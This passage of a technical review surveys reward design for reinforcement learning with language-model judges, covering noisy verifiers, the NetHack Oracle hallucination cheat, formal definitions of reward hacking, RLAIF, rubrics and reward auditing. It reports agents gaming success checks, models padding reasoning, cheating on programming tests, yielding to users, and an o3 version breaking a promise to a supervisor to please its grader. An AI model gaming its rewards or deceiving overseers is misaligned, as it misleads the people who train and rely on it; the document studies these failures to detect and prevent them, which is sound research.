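in the simplest case. (The t in dp/dt is time.) Here η sets the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so bad answers become rarer if J is above 0 and more common if it is below 0. According to this theory, noise slows learning but does not change the final outcome as long as J stays positive.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python problems. Unit tests checked whether each program worked, and a script randomly flipped some of the results. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 per cent of a separate set of problems on the first attempt.

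| Good answers rewarded (t) | Bad answers rewarded (b) | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The collapse just below 0 is striking because the checker was only slightly worse than a coin toss. The experiment covered only two passes through the problems, so it doesn't show whether the noisier runs would eventually have caught up.

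At the same J of 0.3, false positives did slightly more harm than false negatives. The formula may explain this, since a smaller σ means faster learning. If 12.8 per cent of the answers are good, σ is about 0.19 when the checker makes only false negative errors and 0.44 when it makes only false positive errors, so false negatives slow learning less at first. Late in training, when most answers are good, the formula predicts the reverse.

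This limit is less reassuring for a game-playing agent that gets a reward at every step, because it can collect more mistaken rewards by carrying on for longer. The language model gets only one reward for a whole answer. The judge that Pignatelli and colleagues tested on single steps had a J of about 0.19 when it generated its own subgoals, which is above the limit, but it wrongly approved 78 per cent of the steps that achieved nothing. At a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that never finished could expect a total discounted reward of about 16 from such mistakes.

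The limit also assumes that errors are random. Suppose the checker's only mistake is to accept the 1 per cent of bad answers that share some feature. J starts at 0.99. Training rewards these answers as much as good ones, so both become more common while the other bad answers disappear. Eventually the checker accepts nearly all the bad answers that remain, and J is close to 0. Rad and colleagues wrote equations that allow error rates to change in this way, but they kept the rates fixed in their experiments and left language models as judges for future work.

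### Where the errors come from

The judge makes some mistakes because it lacks the information it needs, and a better language model would make them too. Most NetHack screens have no message, so a judge that reads only messages has no information about most of the game. When Klissarov and colleagues asked Llama 2 to compare an empty message with one about solid stone, it added that the player's surroundings, inventory and dungeon level would have been more helpful. The solution is a caption with more information, such as the player statistics that MaestroMotif added.

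Other errors come from the judge's biases. Motif's judge tended to prefer longer messages, and the researchers warn that this may have made the reward worse. The bias is systematic, so more comparisons would not remove it. But it did not always outweigh other factors, since one of the lowest-scoring messages is a long one in which a character lets the player off with a spanking.

A judge can also misread an environment whose rules differ from those in its training data. Klissarov and colleagues measured Llama 3's perplexity on descriptions of Wordle's normal rules and the rules of the version with altered colours. Perplexity is higher when a language model is worse at predicting a text, and it was 5.06 for the normal rules and 6.97 for the new ones. Since the difference was modest, they tried the simplest remedy, adding hints about the new rules to the prompt, which was enough.

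Hints are less useful when the model judging the images can't interpret them. On the task of sweeping an object into a hole, where PaliGemma's reward had led to only 15 per cent success, its perplexity on captions for the images was 16.03. The researchers had GPT-4o caption some of these images and trained PaliGemma to reproduce the captions. About 100 captioned images were enough to improve the agent greatly, even though the captions described the images without indicating which ones showed more progress.

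This extra training barely affected PaliGemma's results on general tests of image understanding. When the researchers instead trained it to control the arm directly by imitating an expert, it lost some of its earlier knowledge whenever it improved significantly.

### Letting the judge abstain, or asking it again

Motif let its judge answer "none" because the simplest protection against a bad guess is to let the judge decline to choose. This works only if the judge declines when its choice would be unreliable. In SPEAR's tests, vision-language models declined to choose between most pairs of nearly identical frames, but more than a third of the choices they did make were wrong.

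Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, estimate the judge's uncertainty by asking the same question several times. They take two consecutive states from the environment, ask which is closer to the goal, and train a reward model on all the answers with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. If a share c of the answers favours state a, the loss for that pair is lowest when

σ(a) − σ(b) = log(c / (1 − c))

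where σ is now the score of a state. Nine answers out of ten in favour of a give a difference of 2.20, six out of ten give 0.41, and an even split gives 0. The agent's reward is the difference between the score of its new state and the score of the previous one:

r = σ(sₜ) − σ(sₜ₋₁)

When the judge's verdicts on a step conflict, the reward for that step is close to zero, and the agent has to learn from other steps where the verdicts are clearer. If the reward were the score itself, the agent could keep collecting reward just by staying in a high-scoring state.

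Asking a judge the same question repeatedly can't reveal a systematic error, because a judge that gives the same wrong answer ten times looks completely certain. The method also works only if the answers vary. The judges that Subasic and colleagues tested had little randomness in their replies and varied much more when the wording changed, so rephrasing the question might be a better test of uncertainty than repeating it exactly.

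### Rewarding progress only once

Lin and colleagues' reward is closely related to potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the environment's reward for each move. The potential Φ can be any estimate of how good a state is, including a judge's. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this addition never changes which policy is best. Huang and colleagues explain that this is because it changes the value of every action in a given state by the same amount.

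The proof is short. Added up over an episode with discounting, each Φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except at the two ends. If the potential is 0 when the episode ends, the total is

−Φ(s₀)

where s₀ is the starting state. No action can change this total, so two policies that start in the same place always keep the same order.

Suppose the judge's mistake in the earlier example gives the area beside the wall a potential of 0.1, while the rest of the route has 0. With γ at 0.95, the agent gets 0.095 for arriving at the wall and loses 0.005 for every step it stays there. If it stays forever, the gain and the losses add up to 0 instead of 2. The mistake can't make the wall better than the goal, though it can still waste time early in training by attracting the agent there.

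Lin and colleagues' method doesn't get the full guarantee. Their formula leaves out γ, and their agents learn without the environment's reward, so there is no correct reward for the shaping to preserve. If the judge consistently ranks the wall above the goal, the policy that earns the most reward is to go to the wall. The formula still prevents agents from collecting the same reward repeatedly by standing still.

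They tested the method in three grid worlds, two of which had locked doors, and on three simulated control tasks. In the world with one door, Llama 3 70B ranked 89 per cent of pairs correctly, and the reward model trained on its answers was right 97 per cent of the time. For Mixtral, a weaker model, accuracy rose from 65 to 74 per cent. Such gains would be expected if many of the errors were random. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 started at 54 per cent and gained only one point, because its answers held little correct information to recover.

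With one query per pair and a good judge, rewarding differences in score usually worked better than rewarding the scores themselves. With the two weaker judges, both methods failed in the worlds with locked doors. Asking Mixtral five times made the agents learn faster and reach higher rewards in all four tasks where the researchers tried it.

Another experiment used artificial rankings that were 60 per cent accurate. With one answer per pair, the agent's average return was about 0, and with ten answers it was almost optimal. If each answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority of ten answers is right 63 per cent of the time, tied 20 per cent and wrong 17 per cent. Ties give no reward, and the reward model can average out some of the remaining errors across similar states.

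These artificial errors were random, which is the easiest case. Systematic errors may have hurt learning in a control task where a one-legged robot had to hop forward without falling. The judge was prompted to compare the robot's speed in two states, and the weaker judges favoured going faster over simply moving forward. Lin and colleagues suspect that this preference is why the method did worse than using the scores directly.

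### Checking a reward before training

Training an agent takes a lot of compute, so it is worth checking the reward for mistakes first. If the reward is based on text, a researcher can score messages that the reward model hasn't trained on and read the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. This takes minutes and requires some knowledge of the game. Klissarov and colleagues used this method to find that "It's a wall." was among Motif's highest-scoring messages, and that a prompt about combat raised the score for attacking the pet.

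High perplexity on a description of the rules can indicate that the environment is unfamiliar to the judge. A few comparisons with obvious answers can then show whether the judge applies the rules correctly. For rewards based on images, Huang and colleagues' mismatched recordings are a useful test and need no new human labels. If a recording of an arm opening a drawer scores as highly when played backwards, the reward model probably can't distinguish opening from closing. Developers can also measure t and b separately, because a single accuracy figure may hide a high rate of false positives.

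All of these tests check judgements one at a time, but an agent learns from their sum. A more complete test would have people rank whole trajectories from best to worst, then compare their ranking with the ranking by total discounted reward. Kendall's τ, which Liang and colleagues used for robot videos, can measure how well the two agree. The trajectories should include bad behaviour that earns reward steadily, such as waiting, going in circles or stopping just short of the goal. In the example with the wall, two trajectories would be enough. People would rank the agent that reaches the goal above the agent beside the wall, but the reward function gives the former 0.36 and the latter 2.

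A good result covers only the kinds of behaviour somebody thought to include, so the comparison is worth repeating with the agent's own episodes as it learns. If the agent will also receive the environment's reward, the totals need to include it, because the sum of two rewards can favour behaviour that neither favours alone.

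## When combined rewards lead an agent to cheat

In their experiments with Motif, Klissarov and colleagues found that an agent cheated when trained on the sum of two rewards. On NetHack's Oracle task, agents trained on only the task's reward or only the judge's reward never succeeded. An agent trained on the sum succeeded about 30 per cent of the time, and no earlier method had made progress on the task without human demonstrations. But in the successful episodes, the agent almost never left the first level of the dungeon, even though the Oracle lives at least four levels further down.

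### Meeting the Oracle on the first level

The Oracle is a character who lives in one of the dungeon's two branches. D'Oro (2023), in *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, explains how the environment checks for success. If the Oracle's symbol is in a square next to the agent, the task is complete. The agent learned to pass this check in four steps:

1. It runs in circles on the first level, surviving for thousands of steps, until a monster called a yellow mold appears.
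2. It kills the mold and eats the corpse, which makes it hallucinate. Monsters now look like random creatures and characters from other parts of the game.
3. It lets a monster come close and does not attack it.
4. The monster's appearance changes until it happens to be the Oracle's, and the environment declares success.

A NetHack player who commented on the LessWrong copy of the post doubted the 30 per cent figure. The game has about 385 types of monster, so an agent would need around 137 turns beside a monster for a 30 per cent chance of seeing the Oracle, and a beginner's character would not live that long. One of the project's two lead researchers looked again and found that pressing Enter changes the monster's hallucinated appearance without letting game time pass, so the monster can't attack. On the player's figures, a thousand presses would give a 93 per cent chance of seeing it as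 the Oracle.

D'Oro calls this wireheading, which means interfering with the signal that a reward depends on. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes exploits of an evaluator, such as playing on a judge's biases, from exploits of the environment, such as rewriting tests or altering what a camera records. In the Oracle trick, the agent exploited the environment and didn't have to fool the judge.

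The trick also casts doubt on other results from this task. Zheng and colleagues mention the problem but keep the task "for completeness", so the success rates they report for ONI and Motif may include hallucinated Oracles. The finding that only the largest Llama 2 judge led agents to the Oracle consistently is also uncertain, because the agents trained with that judge may just have been better at cheating.

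### Two ingredients

Klissarov and colleagues named this misalignment by composition. They define it as misaligned behaviour that emerges when an agent optimizes a combination of rewards, each of which leads to aligned behaviour if optimized alone. In their explanation, the task's reward contained the loophole, and the agent learned the skills to reach it from the judge's reward. An agent with only the task's reward learned nothing, so it could not survive long enough to meet a yellow mold and exploit it.

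The judge's reward may also have helped more directly. The messages it scored highest include several about killing monsters and two that offer the player a corpse to eat. An agent rewarded for killing monsters and standing over their corpses has already learned much of step 2. But there is no evidence that the judge rewarded hallucination itself, and once the agent had found the trick, the task's reward was by far the larger part of the sum.

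To test whether Motif could do the task without cheating, the researchers changed the success check so that the agent couldn't pass it while hallucinating. The agent trained on both rewards still found the Oracle, though less often than it had passed the original check. An agent trained on the judge's reward alone did only slightly better than the baselines. So the skills learned from the judge's reward were useful for more than cheating, and one extra condition was enough to block this cheat. The new check may still have other loopholes, and the researchers could write it only because they had watched the agent.

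An agent trained with a reworded prompt also went down the dungeon instead of cheating, even with the original check. The cheat therefore depended on both the faulty check and something about the reward the judge gave with the original prompt.

### Harmless rewards, or an agent too weak to do harm?

The definition requires each reward to lead to aligned behaviour on its own. The agent trained on the task's reward was harmless only because it was incompetent, which is a much weaker condition than the reward's best policy being harmless. The invented numbers below illustrate the difference by giving the total reward for three policies in two cases that differ only in the task's reward.

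| Policy | Judge's reward | Task's reward, case A | Sum, case A | Task's reward, case B | Sum, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes down to the Oracle | 2 | 45 | 47 | 50 | 52 |
| Plays carefully, never finds the Oracle | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Hallucinates the Oracle | 10 | 50 | 60 | 45 | 55 |

In case A, the cheat is the best policy for the task's reward alone. An agent trained on that reward seems harmless until it is skilled enough to find the cheat. In case B, the honest route scores highest on the task's reward and careful play scores highest on the judge's reward. The cheat comes second on both but has the highest total. Combining the rewards therefore causes the cheating, and an agent trained on either one alone would not settle on it, however skilled it became.

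The experiment can't show which case applies to NetHack, because the agent with only the task's reward never found either route. But discounting favours speed and the dungeon changes every game, so a perfect player would probably walk down in most games and hallucinate when a yellow mold was close to the start. If so, maximizing the task's reward alone would also lead to cheating in some games. "Misalignment by composition" would still describe what training found, but part of the fault it attributes to combining the rewards would lie in the task's check.

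### What makes a reward hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a definition that does not depend on how good the agent is. Two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

J₁(π) is the average discounted total reward that policy π earns under the first reward function. In practice, one function stands for what the designer wants and the other is the reward the agent gets.

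Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot's reward is 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms, the pair of rewards is hackable, because the robot's reward ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, and the owner's ranks them the other way. If the robot's reward is 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, because the robot can never increase its reward by switching to a set of rooms worth less to the owner.

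The definition implies that a sum of rewards with positive weights can be hackable only if at least one of those rewards is. If the sum ranks the cheat above the honest route, at least one reward must rank them that way too. In case B, it is the judge's reward, which gives 10 to the cheat and 2 to the honest route. Adding other rewards can bring out such a fault or make it worse.

Hardly any reward meets that standard. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies may act at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives all policies the same value. Even the reward for the robot with two rewarded rooms fails. Cleaning the attic half the time earns the robot 0.5 and cleaning only the kitchen earns it 0, but these policies are worth 0.5 and 1 to the owner. The researchers acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and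 that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. The definition doesn't address whether training will find the bad policy, which decided the outcome in NetHack.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition of reward hacking. The agent's reward must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and hacking occurs when the optimized policy does worse than the base policy on the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the rewards its method repairs are not hackable in this sense.

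The Oracle case fits this definition badly. If the base policy never finds the Oracle, its true reward is 0, and an agent that only hallucinates the Oracle also gets 0. The agent does no worse than the base policy, so its behaviour isn't hacking under this definition.

### Why adding the judge's reward carries no guarantee

Unlike potential-based shaping, Motif's reward may change which policy is best. Discounting could cause this on the Oracle task, even though success adds 500 to the sum and a good new message adds only about 0.1. The Oracle may be thousands of steps away, and if γ is 0.999, reaching an Oracle more than about 8,500 steps away is worth less now than a single good message.

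*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a small change in reward can change the best policy. In its main example, an agent cycles through three states. It spends a long time in the first, receives a negative reward in the second, and earns a large reward in the third. If a cycle has 100 steps at 0, one at −1 and one at 10, the average reward is about 0.09 a step. The second state is only a means to the third, but a designer might give it a small bonus for leading there. If the bonus raises its reward from −1 to 0.2, a full cycle averages 0.1 a step, while staying in the second state earns 0.2. The agent's best policy is then to stay in the second state forever, where its true reward is −1 a step.

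Motif also rewards opening doors as if it were a goal in itself, although the message count removes the incentive to stay at one door. Even potential-based shaping would not have prevented cheating on the Oracle task, because it preserves the best policy for the task's reward as the environment computes it, and in case A that policy is to cheat.

### When the learned reward is the faulty part

D'Oro expected similar problems in chatbots, because developers often train them on several rewards at once. Later cases with language models do involve summed rewards, but the fault tends to be in the learned reward rather than the success check.

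Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small language model on mathematics problems. They rewarded it for a correct final answer and added a reward model's score for each step of its reasoning. The reward model gave positive and sometimes high scores to steps that contributed nothing, so the language model learned to add more and more of them, some just a single word or an emoji. One solution reached a return of 146 this way. The language model ended up less accurate than one rewarded only for correct answers.

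The step scores were exploitable by themselves, so this is not strictly misalignment by composition. The reward for correct answers was sound but too small to outweigh the step scores.

Gao and colleagues tried two remedies that limit the total reward. Clip subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with 0. With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scores 0.97 gets 0 and an empty step that scores 0.13 gets −0.77, so adding empty steps can't raise the total. Delta uses the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, so most of the scores cancel out when the rewards are added, much as in Lin and colleagues' reward for progress. Both remedies made training more stable on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

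Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes a related failure in an agent that answers questions by searching. Its reward was a weighted sum of five components, and the agent could collect easy points for good behaviour while its answers got worse. Verma's remedy is to make the behaviour points depend on correctness. In the simplest version of such a gate, an answer earns

r = c × (1 + b)

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is the behaviour score. A wrong answer with a behaviour score of 0.5 would earn 0.5 from a plain sum, but it earns nothing here. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a method called Posterior-GRPO does something similar for programming, by rewarding the reasoning only if the finished program works.

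A gate gives no credit for a good attempt that fails. *Cliff* (2026) describes a compromise in which a wrong answer can earn partial credit for the reasoning before its first mistake. Because this credit grows with length, a long wrong answer could outrank a short correct one. The paper shows that this can't happen if the weight on partial credit is below the length of a correct answer divided by the maximum length, or about 0.3 in its experiments. The weight would have to be much smaller to keep the model from gaining by padding its reasoning, and the main experiments set it to 0.

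All these safeguards rely on a trustworthy check of the final result, which the Oracle task lacked. A gate would have withheld the judge's reward until the agent first succeeded, leaving the agent without guidance when it most needed some. It would then have given the reward to an agent that was hallucinating. Penalties for known exploits, which *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) adds to a reward for correctness, would have required somebody to anticipate the yellow mold.

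Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward only to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before anyone relies on it. For the Oracle task, recording the dungeon level at each success would have been a sufficient check.

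## Prompted judges in the training of language models

The agent can also be a language model, in which case an episode is usually a single answer. The state is the user's question plus the answer so far, each new piece of text is an action, and the reward normally arrives only when the answer is complete. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that the discount factor is commonly 1 because every answer ends.

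A judge of written answers needs no captions, since it can read everything the agent did. But this also lets a chatbot earn undeserved rewards by writing answers that sound better than they are. A NetHack agent can affect its reward only by making things happen in the game.

### Constitutional AI

In 2022, Bai and colleagues started with a chatbot trained only to be helpful, which would therefore help with harmful requests. They had it criticise and rewrite its harmful answers according to written principles, then trained a new model on the rewritten answers. This model wrote two answers to each of 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, and a judge chose the less harmful answer. One of the 16 principles for this choice was to pick the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

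The researchers recorded the probability that the judge gave to each option, not just its choice. They trained a reward model on these probabilities and on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and the reward model scored the chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning. As in Motif, the judging was complete before the agent started training.

The program picked one of the 16 principles at random for each comparison. Bai and colleagues found that this made the reward model more robust than using the same principle throughout did, probably for the same reason that varying the wording of a prompt should help.

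Asking the judge to reason step by step made it more accurate, but also pushed its probabilities close to 0 or 100 per cent, and the chatbot learned to give more extreme answers. The researchers fixed this by limiting the probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent, which keeps the judge's choice of answer but makes the preference much weaker. In the Bradley-Terry model, a probability of 98 per cent corresponds to a gap of 3.9 between the two answers' scores, and 60 per cent to a gap of 0.4.

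Human raters found the resulting chatbots less harmful than ones trained on human labels for harmfulness, and the new chatbots almost never dodged a question. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the raters had instructions to prefer an explained objection to an evasive reply. The people who labelled the older training data had no such instructions and often rewarded evasion.

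With too much training, the chatbots became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to harmful prompts. Such a phrase fits almost any sensitive conversation, so a chatbot can use it without understanding the question. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction. This seemed to help when they read the answers, but they did not measure the effect.

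### Reward models and direct scores

Constitutional AI mixed human and machine preferences, so it couldn't show how well the machine's preferences worked alone. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested this in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* by training otherwise identical models on either human or machine preferences. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and RLHF for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The judge and the models being trained all came from Google's PaLM 2 series.

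The researchers had the judge compare two answers twice, in opposite orders, and averaged the resulting probabilities. This reduced the effect of position, since judges, especially small ones, often favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. The researchers then trained a reward model on the averages.

They also tried using the judge without a reward model. In this version, the judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10, and the score is

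s = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

where P(i) is the probability that the judge gives to the rating i. If it gives 20 per cent to a 6, 50 per cent to a 7 and 30 per cent to an 8, the score is 7.1. A program then rescales the score to lie between −1 and 1.

The table's first two columns of figures show how often people preferred the trained model's answers to those of a baseline without reinforcement learning. The last column shows the share of replies people considered harmless, which was 64 per cent for the baseline.

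| Source of the reward | Summaries preferred | Helpful replies preferred | Harmless replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, human preferences | 73% | 64% | 76% |
| Reward model, large judge's preferences | 71% | 63% | 88% |
| Reward model, small judge's preferences | 68% | – | – |
| Direct scores from the small judge | 74% | 66% | – |

Training on the large judge's preferences worked about as well as training on human ones for summaries and helpfulness, and the researchers estimate that the judge's preferences cost less than a tenth as much. People evaluated the final results, which makes this stronger evidence than a test graded by another prompted judge. Both kinds of training made answers longer, but both still improved on the baseline after the researchers corrected for length.

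The small judge agreed with human preferences about summaries 62.7 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for the large one. Yet the models trained on the two judges' preferences did not differ significantly, so many of the small judge's errors may have averaged out. Adding examples to the prompt did not help the judge with summaries, and eight examples reduced its agreement with people from 77.4 to 69.8 per cent. In Kwon and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, examples had been essential for GPT-3.

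Direct scores worked better than the reward model when both used the small judge, and people preferred summaries from the model trained with direct scores 60 per cent of the time. Klissarov and colleagues found the opposite in NetHack, where ratings did much worse than comparisons. The difference may be because the reward model became stale during training, or because the judge rated complete answers instead of isolated game messages. Direct scoring requires a query for every answer, which is practical for a chatbot but not for hundreds of games running at once.

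Both studies used models far weaker than those of 2026, so their percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the underlying concern has not changed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that a judge does. Any systematic difference between the two becomes part of the reward.

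### A rubric for every question

A request for a rating from 1 to 10 leaves the judge to decide what matters. A rubric is a written list of criteria, each with a weight. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program calculates the reward:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and c is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small language model this way on about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. A stronger language model had written a separate rubric for each question, using a reference answer.

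One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table simplifies the rubric and applies it to two invented answers. Answer A does the calculation correctly but recommends all 780 units. Answer B recommends 150 and explains why, but leaves out the calculation.

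| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Interprets the blood values as severe | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoids the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
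| **Weighted sum, out of 5.3** | | **2.7** | **2.6** |
| **Reward** | | **0.51** | **0.49** |

The judge has made no mistakes, but the dangerous answer gets the higher reward. The training algorithm compares answers to the same question, so it would push the model slightly towards answer A. A designer could prevent this by weighting the dose much more heavily, or by withholding all the other points if the dose is wrong, as in Verma's gate.

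Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. A judge that rates the answer as a whole can let the wrong dose outweigh everything else, and this version did best overall. The next table shows how models trained with different rewards scored on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by doctors.

| Information given to the judge during training | HealthBench score |
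|---|---|
| No rubric | 23.9% |
| A reference answer but no rubric | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a language model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a language model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A judge given the reference answer but no rubric reached 31.7 per cent, so much of the gain over plain ratings came from the reference answer. A generic rubric, with the same criteria for every question, did worse than rubrics written for each question because it left out criteria that mattered for particular questions.

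GPT-4o mini both gave the rewards in training and graded the main HealthBench results, so some of the improvement may reflect answers that suited this judge. A multiple-choice science test avoids the problem because each question has a known answer. The best rubric method's relative improvement over plain ratings was up to 7 per cent on that test, compared with up to 31 per cent on HealthBench.

Rubrics were especially useful for weak judges. In a test with judges of different sizes, models trained with rubrics scored between 0.250 and 0.279, compared with 0.220 to 0.254 for models trained with plain ratings. Checking whether an answer recommends 150 units is easier than deciding whether it deserves a 6 or a 7.

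### Rewards checked by a program

Many mathematics and programming tasks need no judge, because a program can compare the final answer with the correct one or run the code on a set of tests. Researchers call the resulting scores verifiable rewards. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a verifiable reward is equivalent to a rubric with a single criterion that a program checks.

A program that checks a model's final answer is unaffected by a confident tone, but it also does not detect problems it was not written to check for. It gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound derivation. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of reward hacking that the model may therefore learn to guess and then invent the reasoning. A prompted judge can read the reasoning, but it also misses some errors.

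Researchers combine program checks with rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes one study that used program checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. The mixture worked better than either reward alone. Another study used rubrics to penalise faulty steps in mathematical solutions that would have passed a check of the final answer.

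A crude program can also be worse than a judge. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. When the reward came from a program that checked only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusals, it rose throughout training while the answers got worse. A much larger model, used as an evaluator, classed 42.6 per cent of the smallest model's answers as reward hacking. Checking for keywords from a reference answer reduced this to 25.5 per cent, but also checking for keywords describing the image raised it to 27.7 per cent, because the model could mention objects without having identified them in the picture.

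Using larger models did not solve the problem. With the crudest reward, the evaluator classified only 18.3 per cent of the largest model's answers as reward hacking, but rated 54.9 per cent of them worse than the answers the model gave before reinforcement learning.

On a separate chart task, the researchers checked the visual evidence with a vision-language model instead of keywords, and this reduced reward hacking. However, they tested the keywords and the judge on different tasks, so the two methods can't be compared directly. They also used the judge model as an evaluator elsewhere in the study, which may have made it look better than it was.

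### Higher scores without better answers

Writing longer answers and agreeing with the user are two common ways for a language model to raise its score without improving its answers. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured both, along with cheating on programming tests. The table gives their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

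| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Training with a repaired reward model | Training with an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in when a user disputes a correct answer | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average length of an answer, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Cheats on programming tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

Ordinary training made the answers 2.4 times as long, but their overlap with reference summaries rose only from 22.8 to 24.1 on a 100-point scale. Training with the auditor produced shorter answers, which scored 25.0.

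The auditor is a small network that learns to recognise undeserved rewards. A second model, the hacker, trains to get high scores from a fixed reward model without being caught. The auditor meanwhile learns to tell the hacker's answers from good ones by examining the reward model's internal activity. When ordinary training begins, the reward becomes

r = R × A^γ

where R is the original score, A is the auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine, and γ sets the strength of the correction. At γ = 1, a suspicious answer with a score of 8 and an A of 0.1 earns 0.8, while an honest one with a score of 6 and an A of 0.95 earns 5.7.

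For the "repaired" column, the researchers retrained the reward model on the hacker's answers instead of using the auditor. That helped less, perhaps because it corrected the scores only for the kinds of answer the hacker had already produced.

Beigi and colleagues tested learned reward models, not prompted judges. The idea should carry over to a judge whose internal activity developers can inspect, but many commercial judges return only text. Even with the auditor, the model cheated on programming tests nearly five times as often as before reinforcement learning. The researchers also found that a model trained only to cheat on programming tests became 22.5 per cent more likely to give in to users, so a flaw in one kind of reward may affect behaviour elsewhere.

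In the extreme case, an answer may look like a solution but have no content. A prompted judge that responds to signs of careful work instead of checking the result can fail in the same way as the reward model in Gao and colleagues' experiment, which approved empty reasoning steps. Even a low rate of such errors can be serious if they are systematic.

A more capable judge should make fewer of these mistakes, and in Lee and colleagues' tests, larger judges agreed with people more often. But updating the judge occasionally may not be enough. Wang and colleagues warn that a judge and the model it trains can develop the same blind spots as they adapt to each other.

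Adding known faults to the rubric takes fewer resources, but the evidence that it helps is weak. Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics listed mistakes to avoid, and removing those items left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2 per cent. They suspect that the language model that wrote the rubrics predicted mistakes poorly. A developer who revises the rubric after reading the trained model's answers has better information, but each revision fixes only the faults that someone has noticed.

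### Learning what the grader rewards

Unlike a NetHack policy, a large language model has learned from a great deal of text about training, tests and grading. It could use this knowledge to work out what its grader rewards and act accordingly, even when the user wants something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model acts just like a well-behaved one whenever the grader rewards what the user wants.

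The researchers therefore created a conflict. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader rewarded a certain style of Python code and users preferred the alternative. The other set reversed these preferences. If f is one of the styles, the gap is

R(G prefers f, U prefers the other) − R(U prefers f, G prefers the other)

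where R is the share of programs in style f, G is the grader and U stands for users. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Documents about the grader alone would not have been enough, because a model might adopt the grader's style on the assumption that users wanted it too.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run without safety training. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 programming tests, all three gaps in the grader's favour grew during the run, while the gaps between the other parties changed much less.

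In one test of honesty, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but can't finish the work without it. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finished tasks and leadership that wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap, percentage points |
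|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

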